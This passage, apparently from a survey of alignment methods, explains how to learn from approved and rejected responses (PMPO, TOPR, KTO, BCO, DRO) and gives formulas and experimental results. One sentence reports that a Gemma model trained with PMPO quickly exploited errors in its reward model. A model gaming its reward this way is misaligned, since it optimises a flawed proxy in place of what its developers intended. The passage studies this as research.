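The exact weight differs between prompts. It is about 1.05 when people reject 95% of responses and 10 when they reject 10%. PMPO simplifies this to one constant, β, and maximises

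α·E_approved[log π(y|x)] − (1 − α)·E_rejected[log π(y|x)] − β·KL(π_ref‖π)

The constant α sets the balance between approved and rejected responses. At α = 1 and β = 0 the method is filtered imitation, and at α = 0 it learns only from rejected responses. The KL term is in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. It averages over the reference model's responses, so it becomes large if the new model assigns very low probability to responses the reference model often produces.

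The cancellation works only if the rejected responses come from the reference model. Suppose an older assistant gave the first response 70% of the time, and the current reference model gives it 50% of the time. Subtracting the older assistant's failures then removes more of that response than the "everything" term contains, and the loss again has no lower bound. If the behaviour policy that produced the log is unknown, developers can estimate the "everything" term from all the responses in the log, including those without labels.

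### Tests with successes, failures or both

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested PMPO on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid walk. The policy proposed four actions in each situation, and a learned value function labeled the better two good and the other two bad. PMPO learned from the good actions alone, the bad actions alone or both, and matched or beat MPO on these tasks. When it learned only from bad actions, it needed a β above 1 and could quickly collapse without the KL term. β made little difference when it learned only from good actions.

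An offline test with a robot arm that stacks objects is closer to learning from a poor log. The researchers trained a value function on 140,000 attempts from an earlier training run, then used it to label each step in the first 40,000 as good or bad by the sign of its advantage. The table shows the average reward for different combinations of data.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all 140,000 attempts | 24 |
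| Imitate only the good steps | 27 |
| Imitate everything, with extra weight on the good steps | 26 |
| Imitate everything and push down the bad steps | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The rows for imitating everything use the same recordings, so the jump from 26 to 77 comes from using the bad labels instead of the good ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the dataset to make this effect strong. The early attempts contained many failures and few successes, and the full set also contained plenty of unlabeled data to imitate. The gain from using rejections may be smaller in an ordinary log.

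### Right and wrong answers in mathematics

Separating the two signals is cleaner in mathematics because a program can mark every answer. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 problems. One version learned only from its correct answers and another only from its wrong ones, and both generated new answers throughout training. The table gives the share of test problems that each version solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

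| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training only on wrong answers nearly matched GRPO's first-attempt accuracy and preserved the variety of the model's answers. Training only on correct answers made the model repeat solutions it had already found, so it solved fewer problems when given many attempts. Zhu and colleagues explain that lowering the probability of a wrong step redistributes that probability to other steps in proportion to their existing probabilities. This works well if the right step is among the likely ones, as it often is for a Qwen model with strong mathematical training. They also found that performance declined after hundreds of training steps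 on wrong answers alone, but not when correct answers were included at a tenth of their usual weight.

The result does not hold for all models. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models. Training a similar mathematics model on only correct or only wrong answers helped, though less than training on both. For a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, training on either type alone made it worse. A general base model trained only on wrong answers made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, while training only on correct answers taught it to guess without working through the problem. In a separate test on the mathematics model, giving wrong answers twice the weight of correct ones produced the best validation results.

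*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of breakdown. In theory, pushing down one token (a word or part of a word) should barely raise tokens that make no sense in context, because their probabilities are tiny. But Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales the updates so that all the tokens the model never samples move by about the same amount. If failures outweigh successes, all of these tokens rise, including the nonsensical ones. The effects cancel when failures and successes balance.

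The relative weight of successes and failures affects the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible tokens. Decugis and colleagues found that extra weight on successes makes entropy collapse and extra weight on failures inflates it. They recommend starting with equal weights and favouring failures only if entropy collapses. Their 7-billion-parameter runs gave failures two to three times the weight of successes, whereas their 32-billion-parameter run needed only 1.25 times. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that a sharp rise in entropy consistently accompanies training collapse, and that limiting the updates that cause it makes training more stable.

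Chance also affects whether training stays stable. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two runs with identical settings that both gave failures more weight. One stayed fairly stable, and the other collapsed after about 78 steps.

### Negative-aware fine-tuning

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found another way to learn from failures with a supervised loss. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning, starts from the fact that a model's answers to a question are a mixture of successes and failures. If s is the model's success rate on the question, then

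π_old = s·π_good + (1 − s)·π_bad

where π_good and π_bad are the distributions of its right and wrong answers. Solving for the second gives

π_bad = (π_old − s·π_good) / (1 − s)

The model being trained serves as π_good. It learns from approved responses by ordinary imitation. For a rejected response, the method raises the probability under π_bad, which it can do only by lowering the probability under π_good. In the example with three responses, where s is 0.5, π_good cannot give the second and third responses probabilities above 0.6 and 0.4, because π_bad would then contain negative probabilities. When π_good gives the three responses probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, π_bad correctly gives the first a probability of 1.

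Lowering the probability of a wrong answer reduces its loss, but the reduction levels off. With s = 0.5, lowering the probability to zero reduces the loss by only 0.69. Binary-label losses that compare each response with a reference point also level off, though they use a different formula. Raising the probability of a wrong answer can increase the penalty without limit, so Chen and colleagues cap it. Performance fell when the cap was too loose.

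Chen and colleagues compared their method with filtered imitation on six mathematics benchmarks, using fresh answers in each round. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 31.6 to 48.3 with filtered imitation and to 51.7 with the new method. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 29.6 to 52.8 with filtered imitation and to 59.2 with the new method. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, reached 51.2 on the smaller model and 59.9 on the larger one. Chen and colleagues also prove that their updates are identical to GRPO's when the model trains only on answers it has just generated.

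Training on right answers alone therefore achieved about four-fifths of the larger model's gain. This is compatible with the finding that wrong answers alone are nearly enough, because if a model can already solve many of the problems, either signal can shift probability towards the solutions. Adding the second signal then brings a smaller gain in accuracy and helps to preserve variety.

### Reusing old failures

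A log of past conversations lacks the brake that fresh sampling provides. Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) puts it back by hand. REINFORCE is the basic reinforcement-learning rule that raises or lowers the log-probability of a response in proportion to its reward. TOPR applies this rule in full to successes but multiplies the push on each failure by

min(π(y|x)/μ(y|x), 1)

If the behaviour policy gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.05, the push against that answer has a tenth of its original strength. The push keeps weakening as the answer's probability approaches zero.

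Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a fixed set of its own earlier answers to school mathematics questions. With plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first but ended up producing mostly unusable text. With PPO, it soon stopped improving. DPO worked better, but TOPR was clearly the best. TOPR also did substantially better than training on correct answers alone, mainly because it left fewer questions that the model rarely or never answered correctly.

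The best results came when successes had only 10–20% of the total weight. Developers can set this share without changing the data by subtracting a constant c from every reward. With rewards of +1 and −1 and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, c = 0.7 turns the rewards into 0.3 and −1.7, so successes have 15% of the weight. A negative c raises every reward by the same amount, which is equivalent to also imitating every recorded response a little. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same equivalence for a related method and shows that this added imitation keeps the model close to the recorded data, which is also the purpose of PMPO's KL term.

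Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, worked out what happens without a taper. Suppose a robot's successful grasps are centred at 10 cm and its failed ones at 6 cm. A policy that learns from both settles at

10 + ρ/(1 − ρ)·(10 − 6)

where ρ is the total weight of the failures divided by that of the successes. At ρ = 0.2 the robot aims for 11 cm, which may be an improvement if the successes were themselves mediocre. At ρ = 0.5 it aims for 14 cm, and at ρ = 0.9 for 46 cm. When the weights are equal it drifts away for ever, and when failures dominate, no stable position exists. A sufficiently strong tie to a reference model restores one.

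In a simulated task from Huo and colleagues, giving failures a moderate weight raised the reward above what training on successes alone achieved, but a larger weight caused collapse. Removing the pushes against actions that had already become very unlikely prevented the collapse, while removing those against nearby actions did not. The task was designed so that the best action lay beyond the successes, on the far side from the failures. It therefore shows that failures can help a policy surpass its data, but not how often this happens.

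TOPR can give failures most of the weight because its taper reduces their influence as training goes on. But it needs the probability that the behaviour policy assigned to each response, which a company may not have stored. Huo and colleagues' method needs only the current model's probability, and it weakens the push against a failed response once that response becomes unlikely enough. A small language model trained with this method on a fixed set of answers solved 15.7% of arithmetic puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 14.0% when trained on successes alone.

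### From wrong answers to disliked replies

These experiments differ from a log of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, mostly in ways that make rejections look more useful than they would be in such a log. In the experiments, a program marks every answer by the same rule, whereas users rate few replies and their standards shift. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to subjective tasks.

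Mistaken likes and mistaken dislikes also do different kinds of damage. Imitating a bad reply that a user liked teaches the model one bad reply, while suppressing a good reply that a user disliked shifts probability to other replies that were already likely, which may be worse. In Meta's test of BlenderBot 3, crowdworkers disagreed with about a fifth of users' dislikes, so about a fifth of the replies suppressed would have been acceptable. The most worrying case is a justified refusal that users dislike, because suppressing it may shift much of its probability to compliance with harmful requests.

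Suppressing a disliked reply to an open-ended request, like the pasta recipe that was not vegan, also may not lead to a better one, because the next most likely reply may have the same fault, such as being too long. In mathematics, moving the model away from a wrong answer often moves it towards the right one.

PMPO's language-model test used feedback closer to human approval. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model write four replies to each of 500,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A reward model trained on human comparisons marked the best two as good and the other two as bad. The model could learn from the good replies alone, or from the bad ones alone if β was large enough, but it learned fastest from both. The version that used both was also the quickest to exploit errors in the reward model. When GPT-4 compared its replies with the original model's, its results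 improved at first but began to decline partway through training.

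## Scoring each response against a shared reference point: KTO and BCO

Training against rejected responses on a fixed log requires some way to eventually stop pushing their probability down. PMPO uses a KL term for this, TOPR uses a taper, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses a loss that flattens out. KTO measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability and compares that change with a reference point shared by many examples. Once the change is far from the reference point, the response's label has almost no further effect. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) is similar, but its loss stays steep for examples the model still gets wrong.

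### From gambles to model outputs

KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point z₀ and treat it as a gain or a loss. Using experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that the typical person values an outcome z at

(z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain

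−2.25·(z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss

On this scale, gaining $100 is worth 58, gaining $200 is worth 106 and losing $100 is worth −129. The second $100 adds less than the first, and a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the amount of money with the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training. They also replaced the power curve, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function σ, which is also steep at the reference point and flatter further away.

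The analogy with human judgement is loose, so the case for KTO depends on how well it works. By default, KTO weighs gains and losses equally, and its recommended settings give gains more weight, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly don't judge text by the curve that describes how they gamble.

### The loss

KTO's implicit reward is the log-ratio before scaling:

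r = log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The reference point z₀ is KL(π_θ‖π_ref), the average log-ratio of the responses that the current model would write. The loss has one branch for each label:

approved: λ_D·[1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

rejected: λ_U·[1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The constants λ_D and λ_U weight desirable and undesirable responses, and β controls how quickly the curve flattens. With β = 0.1, z₀ = 2 and both weights at 1, raising a desirable response's log-ratio from 5 to 22 lowers its loss from 0.43 to 0.12. An undesirable response's loss cannot fall below zero, so making that response even rarer reduces the loss less and less.

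Ethayarajh and colleagues give an intuition for the purpose of z₀. Suppose the coding assistant makes an approved function more likely by putting code blocks in every reply. This raises the function's log-ratio, but it also raises the average log-ratio of everything else the assistant writes, so the loss doesn't change. To reduce the loss, the assistant has to learn what set the approved function apart.

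This description fits the loss better than the training. To keep training stable, KTO treats z₀ as a constant when it computes each update. The reference point therefore affects how much each example counts, but it does not directly discourage the model from making blunt changes.

### Estimating the reference point from mismatched pairs

Sampling new responses to calculate z₀ would be slow, so KTO reuses the responses in the current batch and pairs them with the wrong prompts. The first prompt gets the second response, the second prompt gets the third, and so on until the last prompt gets the first response. For m examples, the estimate is

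ẑ₀ = max(0, (1/m)·Σ log(π_θ(y_j|x_i)/π_ref(y_j|x_i)))

where y_j is the response that belongs to the next prompt. If the log-ratios of four mismatched pairs are 3, −1, 4 and 2, all four examples get a reference point of 2. If the average had been −3, the estimate would have been 0, because a true KL divergence is never negative.

The correct pairs would give a distorted average, because datasets often include a response for being an especially good or bad answer to its prompt. Mismatched pairs measure more general drift, such as whether the assistant has become more likely to write explanations whatever the request. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that the estimate is biased, and add that people's standards are biased too, because people give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged.

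If developers have already fine-tuned the model on the approved responses, the estimate soon approaches zero, so they can hold it at zero to save computing time.

In theory, z₀ is defined for a single prompt, but in practice one estimate applies to a whole batch. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) defines it as an average over all the prompts in the dataset. Critics object that a single baseline cannot suit both easy and hard prompts.

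### Which examples KTO leaves out

An approved response pushes its own log-probability up, and a rejected one pushes it down. The strength of the push is

λ·β·σ(β(r − z₀))·[1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

where λ is λ_D or λ_U. Take two approved responses, with β = 0.1 and z₀ = 2. One has a log-ratio of 5 and the other −40:

r = 5: σ(0.3)·[1 − σ(0.3)] = 0.574 × 0.426 = 0.244

r = −40: σ(−4.2)·[1 − σ(−4.2)] = 0.0148 × 0.985 = 0.0146

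The first response gets about 17 times the weight of the second. A log-ratio of −40 can result from modest changes in token probabilities, because it is summed over the whole response. A 200-token response reaches −40 if each token becomes 18% less likely on average.

A response gets such a low log-ratio when the rest of the training data has moved the model away from it. The label may be wrong, as when a developer approves the scrambled list without running the code, and in that case ignoring the approval helps. But the response could also be the first working solution to a request that the assistant nearly always gets wrong, written in a style that the other examples discourage. KTO gives both responses the same small weight because the weight depends only on the distance from z₀.

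Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may therefore fail to learn from hard examples that matter. They suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. With β = 0.01, the two weights differ by only 4%, but KTO then loses most of its protection against mislabelled data.

### Weighting approvals and rejections

When one label is much more common than the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

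1 ≤ λ_D·n_D/(λ_U·n_U) ≤ 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With one approval for every ten rejections, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D is between 10 and 15. If three in four ratings are positive, as for Claude's users, λ_D stays at 1 and λ_U is between 2 and 3.

The range comes from experiments in which a ratio of 4:3 worked best on data from three preference datasets and 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. Favouring approvals probably helps because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones. Where avoiding harm matters more, as in preventing toxic replies, a ratio below 1 may work better.

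The weights also determine which responses training reinforces. Suppose a share q of users would approve a certain response. Approvals push it up with a total weight of λ_D·q, and rejections push it down with λ_U·(1 − q). The response becomes likelier if

q > λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U)

With equal weights, the threshold is a 50% approval rate. With one approval for every ten rejections and λ_D = 10, it is 9%, equal to the average approval rate in the log. With λ_D = 15, it falls to 6%. The rule thus makes KTO reinforce responses with approval rates near or above the log's average, even if most users reject them.

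This is sensible when good behaviour is rare, but it also makes mistaken approvals more harmful, because each one counts as much as 10 to 15 rejections.

### The experiments of 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues first tested whether a good-or-bad signal could be enough to align a model. They trained older Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama models (7 to 30 billion) with an offline variant of PPO, using a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with reference answers from the data, many of them written by people. The simple rewards worked as well as DPO on every model except the largest Llama, but the method was sensitive to its settings.

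KTO did better in the same test. After supervised fine-tuning, it was competitive with DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning, it beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO models trained without fine-tuning tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO models gave answers of about the usual length. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. The ties at small sizes are weak evidence that KTO performs as well as DPO, because the existing preference methods had added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

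To test whether KTO depended on having both halves of each comparison, the researchers removed 90% of its desirable examples and set λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still did at least as well as DPO, but the model was the 7-billion-parameter Llama, on which DPO was easy to beat.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, using only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 65% for KTO trained on all the data and 60% for DPO. These differences are within the margin of error. Human judges saw a larger gap between KTO trained on all the data and DPO, with win rates of 73% and 62% on 214 prompts each, excluding coding and other specialised subjects.

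Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, showed the clearest gains when trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied, difficult reasoning tasks).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
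| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, logarithmic loss that does not flatten for badly wrong examples | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |

Flattening the loss mattered more than the reference point. Fixing z₀ at zero lowered scores by about four points on each test, while switching to the logarithmic loss lowered them by 11 and 9. With a linear loss, performance on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed. But KTO was not the best method on every test. On multilingual question answering, it scored 31.2, below DPO (36.5) and supervised fine-tuning (36.3).

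Almost all of these labels came from splitting comparisons between two responses, not from judging each response on its own. The preferred response was labelled "desirable" and the other "undesirable", even when both were excellent or both were failures. The researchers call this way of making labels naive.

Splitting comparisons also makes the task easier in one respect, because every prompt has one good and one bad label, and so the same 50% approval rate. If only one response per prompt is kept at random, it is still equally likely to be good or bad. A baseline shared by all prompts therefore suits this data better than it suits a real log, such as Liu and colleagues' conversations, on which KTO had mixed results.

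### Contradictory preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why KTO might handle disagreement better than DPO. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and a majority p of people prefer A. The best policy under DPO satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)

If the reference model favours B strongly enough, B remains the likelier response. The exact condition is

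p^(1/β)·π_ref(A) < (1 − p)^(1/β)·π_ref(B)

Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 30% and B 70%, with β = 0.1. If 51% of people prefer A, DPO multiplies the odds of A by 1.49, which raises its probability only to 39%. If 60% prefer A, DPO multiplies the odds by 58, and A reaches 96%. The problem therefore arises when the majority is small or the reference model strongly favors the response that the minority prefers.

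The other half of the theorem is that each KTO update makes A more likely relative to B, if λ_D = λ_U and the reference point stays fixed during the update. This is weaker than it may seem, because the theorem compares the direction of KTO's updates with where DPO's training ends. DPO also moves towards A in this example, from 30% to 39%, and then stops.

KTO's push towards A weakens with distance but never reverses, even when the majority for A is only 51%. Following the majority is right if the minority clicked the wrong button. But if the minority has different needs, following the majority sacrifices those needs, and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that many theories of fairness would reject this.

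### BCO: a classifier whose score is the implicit reward

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, started from ordinary classification instead of psychology. A classifier for thumbs-up and thumbs-down normally has its own output layer. In BCO, its score is the scaled implicit reward

s = β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

and its estimated probability of approval is σ(s). Training the classifier therefore trains the language model itself.

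This classifier's loss is always greater than the DPO loss on the same responses. For any two numbers a and b,

σ(a)·σ(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−(a+b))) < 1/(1 + e^(−(a+b))) = σ(a + b)

Setting a to the preferred response's score, s_w, and b to minus the rejected response's score, −s_l, and then taking negative logarithms gives

−log σ(s_w − s_l) < −log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l)

The left side is the DPO loss, and the right side is the classifier's loss on two separate examples. Lowering the right side to 0.3 guarantees a DPO loss below 0.3. However, the bound can be loose, and the policy that minimizes one loss may not minimize the other.

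Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a number δ from every score. DPO depends only on the difference between two scores, so this shift leaves its loss unchanged. Suppose the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. The DPO loss is 0.13, but the classifier's loss is 1.36, mostly because the rejected response's score of 1 wrongly predicts approval. With δ = 2, the shifted scores are 1 and −1, and the classifier's loss falls to 0.63.

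The best δ for a pair is the midpoint of its two scores. Without pairs, BCO uses the midpoint between the average score of the approved responses and the average score of the rejected ones, smoothed over recent batches. The full loss is

E_approved[−log σ(s − δ)] + E_rejected[−log σ(−(s − δ))]

### How the two losses treat the same example

BCO uses δ as its reference point, as KTO uses z₀, but the logarithm in BCO's loss changes which examples get the most weight. The table gives the weight of an approved response, omitting constants, when β = 0.1 and both methods use a log-ratio of 2 as the reference point.

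| Log-ratio of the approved response | Weight in KTO | Weight in BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −80 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| −40 | 0.015 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 44 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

KTO and BCO both stop updating the model on approved responses that it has already learned. BCO gives the most weight to approved responses that the model scores low, which include both rare solutions to hard requests and responses approved by mistake. It therefore suits clean labels on difficult tasks better than casual ratings.

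KTO and BCO also differ when users disagree about a response. If a share q of users approve of it and the two labels have equal weight, BCO's loss on that response is lowest when s − δ = log(q/(1 − q)), which is about 0.4 for 60% approval and 2.2 for 90%. KTO has no such target. It raises the scores of both responses, more strongly for the one with 90% approval, and slows down only because its loss curve flattens.

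Jung and colleagues also object to the rule that KTO's estimate of z₀ cannot be negative. On their view, this floor keeps the model too close to where it started. If the reference model wrote the recorded responses, their average log-ratio equals −KL(π_ref‖π_θ), so it must fall below zero as the model learns. If approved responses now average −15 and rejected ones −25, with β = 0.1 and z₀ held at 0, KTO gives approvals a weight of 0.15 and rejections 0.07, which pulls the whole set back towards the reference model. A reference point of −20 would give both a weight of 0.24.

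KTO's fixed floor may also help by pulling the log-ratios of approved responses back up when they drift down. BCO's δ follows the average score, so its loss stays the same if the log-ratios of all recorded responses, good and bad, fall by 20. DPO's loss is also unchanged by such a fall, and Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, report falls of this kind for methods that contrast good and bad responses in general.

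### When liked and disliked replies answer different requests

The proof that BCO's loss bounds DPO's compares two responses to the same prompt, but in a real log, the liked and disliked replies may mostly answer different kinds of requests. Suppose 80% of the liked replies answer writing requests and 80% of the disliked ones answer coding requests. The model can then lower its loss by making the recorded writing replies more likely and the recorded code less likely, without learning what separates good code from bad.

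The first version of the BCO paper corrected for this with a density ratio. It multiplied the loss on each disliked reply by

P(prompt | liked)/P(prompt | disliked)

In the example, a disliked writing reply has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a disliked coding reply has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. After weighting, writing replies make up 80% of the disliked set, the same share as in the liked set.

Jung and colleagues estimated the ratio by training a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether its reply was liked. With equal numbers of liked and disliked replies, the ratio is V/(1 − V), where V is the predicted probability of a like. V is a value function for the system that generated the logged replies. The weighting makes the likes and dislikes for each prompt count equally in total, so a reply must be liked more often than other replies to similar prompts before training favours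 it.

If the log contains 100 disliked replies, the correction gives most of the weight to the 20 about writing, so the weighted set is only about as informative as 31 equally weighted replies. The correction also reduces the influence of the coding failures, even though they are the most numerous.

Jung and colleagues tested the weight on UltraFeedback responses written by a single model, counting only the top helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up. GPT-3.5's responses earned far fewer thumbs-up on factual questions than in open conversation. They trained StableLM 2 (1.6 billion parameters) on these labels and compared its answers with GPT-3.5's. StableLM 2 won 12.2% of the comparisons with the plain classifier loss, 13.8% with the shift δ, 14.8% with the density ratio and 16.2% with both.

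KTO failed to improve StableLM 2 in two of three tests that used responses from two Llama 2 models. These tests resemble a real feedback log more closely than split comparisons do, because some kinds of prompt have much higher approval rates than others. The version of the BCO paper published in 2025 nevertheless leaves the density ratio out of the loss.

### BCO, KTO and DPO on newer models

The 2025 version tested Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge. On two datasets of comparisons, KTO and the plain classifier loss both improved on supervised fine-tuning but generally trailed DPO. With δ added, BCO matched DPO in most cases.

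On HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated each response's helpfulness, BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat it only on the two smaller ones. The researchers counted the top score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. For DPO, they paired the responses to each prompt and dropped ties. If one response scored 3 and the other 1, DPO trained the model to prefer the first, while BCO treated both as thumbs-down.

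These results are hard to reconcile with the 2024 experiments, in which KTO beat DPO and a logarithmic loss made KTO much worse. The models, data and judges differed, and the logarithmic variant of KTO used z₀ rather than δ. The learning rate may also have contributed. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO is more sensitive to it than to any other setting and recommend a rate 2 to 10 times that of DPO, but Jung and colleagues varied only the number of passes through the data between methods. The learning rate cannot fully explain the conflict, because KTO beat DPO in 2024 even at DPO's rate. The safest conclusion is that neither loss is better in general, so a developer should try both on a sample of the actual log, tuning the learning rate separately for each.

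### Learning one person's preferences

Later work changes where the labels come from. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to write like a particular person, but that person's past texts included no rejected examples. They treated the person's own texts as approved and other people's texts as rejected.

Applied directly, this idea penalises everything people have in common. If two developers both write working code but comment it differently, training against the second one's functions also discourages code that works. Ma and colleagues therefore treat other people's texts as a mixture of shared and foreign habits, and subtract the shared part with a formula from positive-unlabelled learning:

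L_own + 1/(1 − α)·max(0, L_others − α·L_own as rejected)

L_own is the BCO loss on the person's own texts, labelled as approved, and L_others is the loss on other people's texts, labelled as rejected. The last term is the loss on the person's own texts if they were labelled as rejected instead. The constant α, between 0 and 1, is the estimated overlap between the person and everyone else. When α = 0, the formula becomes ordinary BCO.

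The method also keeps separate running averages of the scores for the two groups and uses their midpoint as the reference point. If it averaged all the scores in a batch together, the reference point would shift towards the larger group's average.

Ma and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on five tasks, such as writing reviews and headlines, and measured how much its wording overlapped with the person's own text. On reviews, ordinary fine-tuning on the person's texts scored 0.319, KTO 0.298, BCO 0.315 and the corrected method 0.353. KTO and BCO scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning on all five tasks, and the corrected method scored highest. Training with wrong negative labels can therefore do more harm than training with no negative labels. But the test measures imitation, and a person may prefer replies that sound nothing like their own writing.

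### Models that don't write from left to right

KTO needs the probability of a whole response. An ordinary language model computes this by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills in many positions at once, so its exact probability for a response is impractical to compute. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang et al., 2025) instead approximates a lower bound on the log-probability by masking random parts of the response and averaging how well the model restores them. Using the same random masks for the trained model and the reference model cancels some of the noise.

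They also replace the mismatched pairs with the average log-ratio of the batch's real pairs. This average requires no extra computation and can be negative. In three settings, this baseline raised the win rate against the original 8-billion-parameter model, LLaDA, by 5 to 9 percentage points compared with no baseline. The best version won 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on another, according to an AI judge. Its score on school mathematics rose from 79.5% to 82.8%, and most other abilities barely changed.

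Jindal and colleagues also varied the balance of labels, adjusting λ_D and λ_U so that both groups kept the same total weight. Removing desirable examples hurt much more than removing undesirable ones. This qualifies the 2024 finding that KTO could do without 90% of its desirable examples. Larger weights preserve the influence of scarce desirable examples, but they cannot replace the variety of the missing ones.

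### A label for each function

When a program fails because of one faulty function, KTO also lowers the probability of the functions that work. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling each function separately.

The Step-KTOder method first has a strong model rewrite a correct solution as several functions and write tests for each. The model being trained then writes its own body for each function. Each of its functions is tested inside the correct program in place of the original, so a failure can't come from a mistake elsewhere. The loss adds a KTO term for each tested function to the usual KTO term for the whole program.

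The function labels identify the faults. When Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs and replaced the functions marked as faulty with correct ones, 74.9% of the programs passed. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions marked as working repaired 1.2%.

The gains from training were smaller. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved on two hard benchmarks.

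| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| DPO | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| KTO | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Step-KTOder | 12.8 | 12.7 |

On BigCodeBench Hard, the improvement over KTO amounts to two more solved problems out of 148. However, the new method stayed ahead on both benchmarks when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. Scores on easier benchmarks hardly changed.

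Much of the benefit came from cases where the two kinds of label disagreed, such as a program that passed its overall tests even though one function failed its own tests. When the researchers ignored these disagreements, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell to 11.5%, the same as KTO's.

They also tried replacing the tests with an AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini. Its labels matched the test results for 94% of the faulty functions but only 52% of the working ones, so it labeled nearly half of the working functions faulty. Training on its labels lowered performance, most on the two hard benchmarks.

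## Learning how good a response each prompt allows: Direct Reward Optimisation

KTO and BCO measure each response against a reference point that many prompts share. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which Richemond and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead learns a separate value for each prompt, so a thumbs-up counts for more on a request that the assistant usually gets wrong.

### From the exact solution to a squared error

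DRO starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. With τ in place of β for the strength of the penalty, the solution satisfies

r(x,y) − V*(x) = τ·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where V*(x) is τ·log Z(x), the best score that any policy can reach on the prompt. DPO removes V*(x) by subtracting one such equation from another. DRO treats it as a second unknown. For any other policy π and value function V, the two sides of the equation differ, and DRO minimises the squared difference:

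L(π,V) = ½·E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − τ·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²]

The average runs over the recorded prompts and responses, so training needs no reward model and no new responses.

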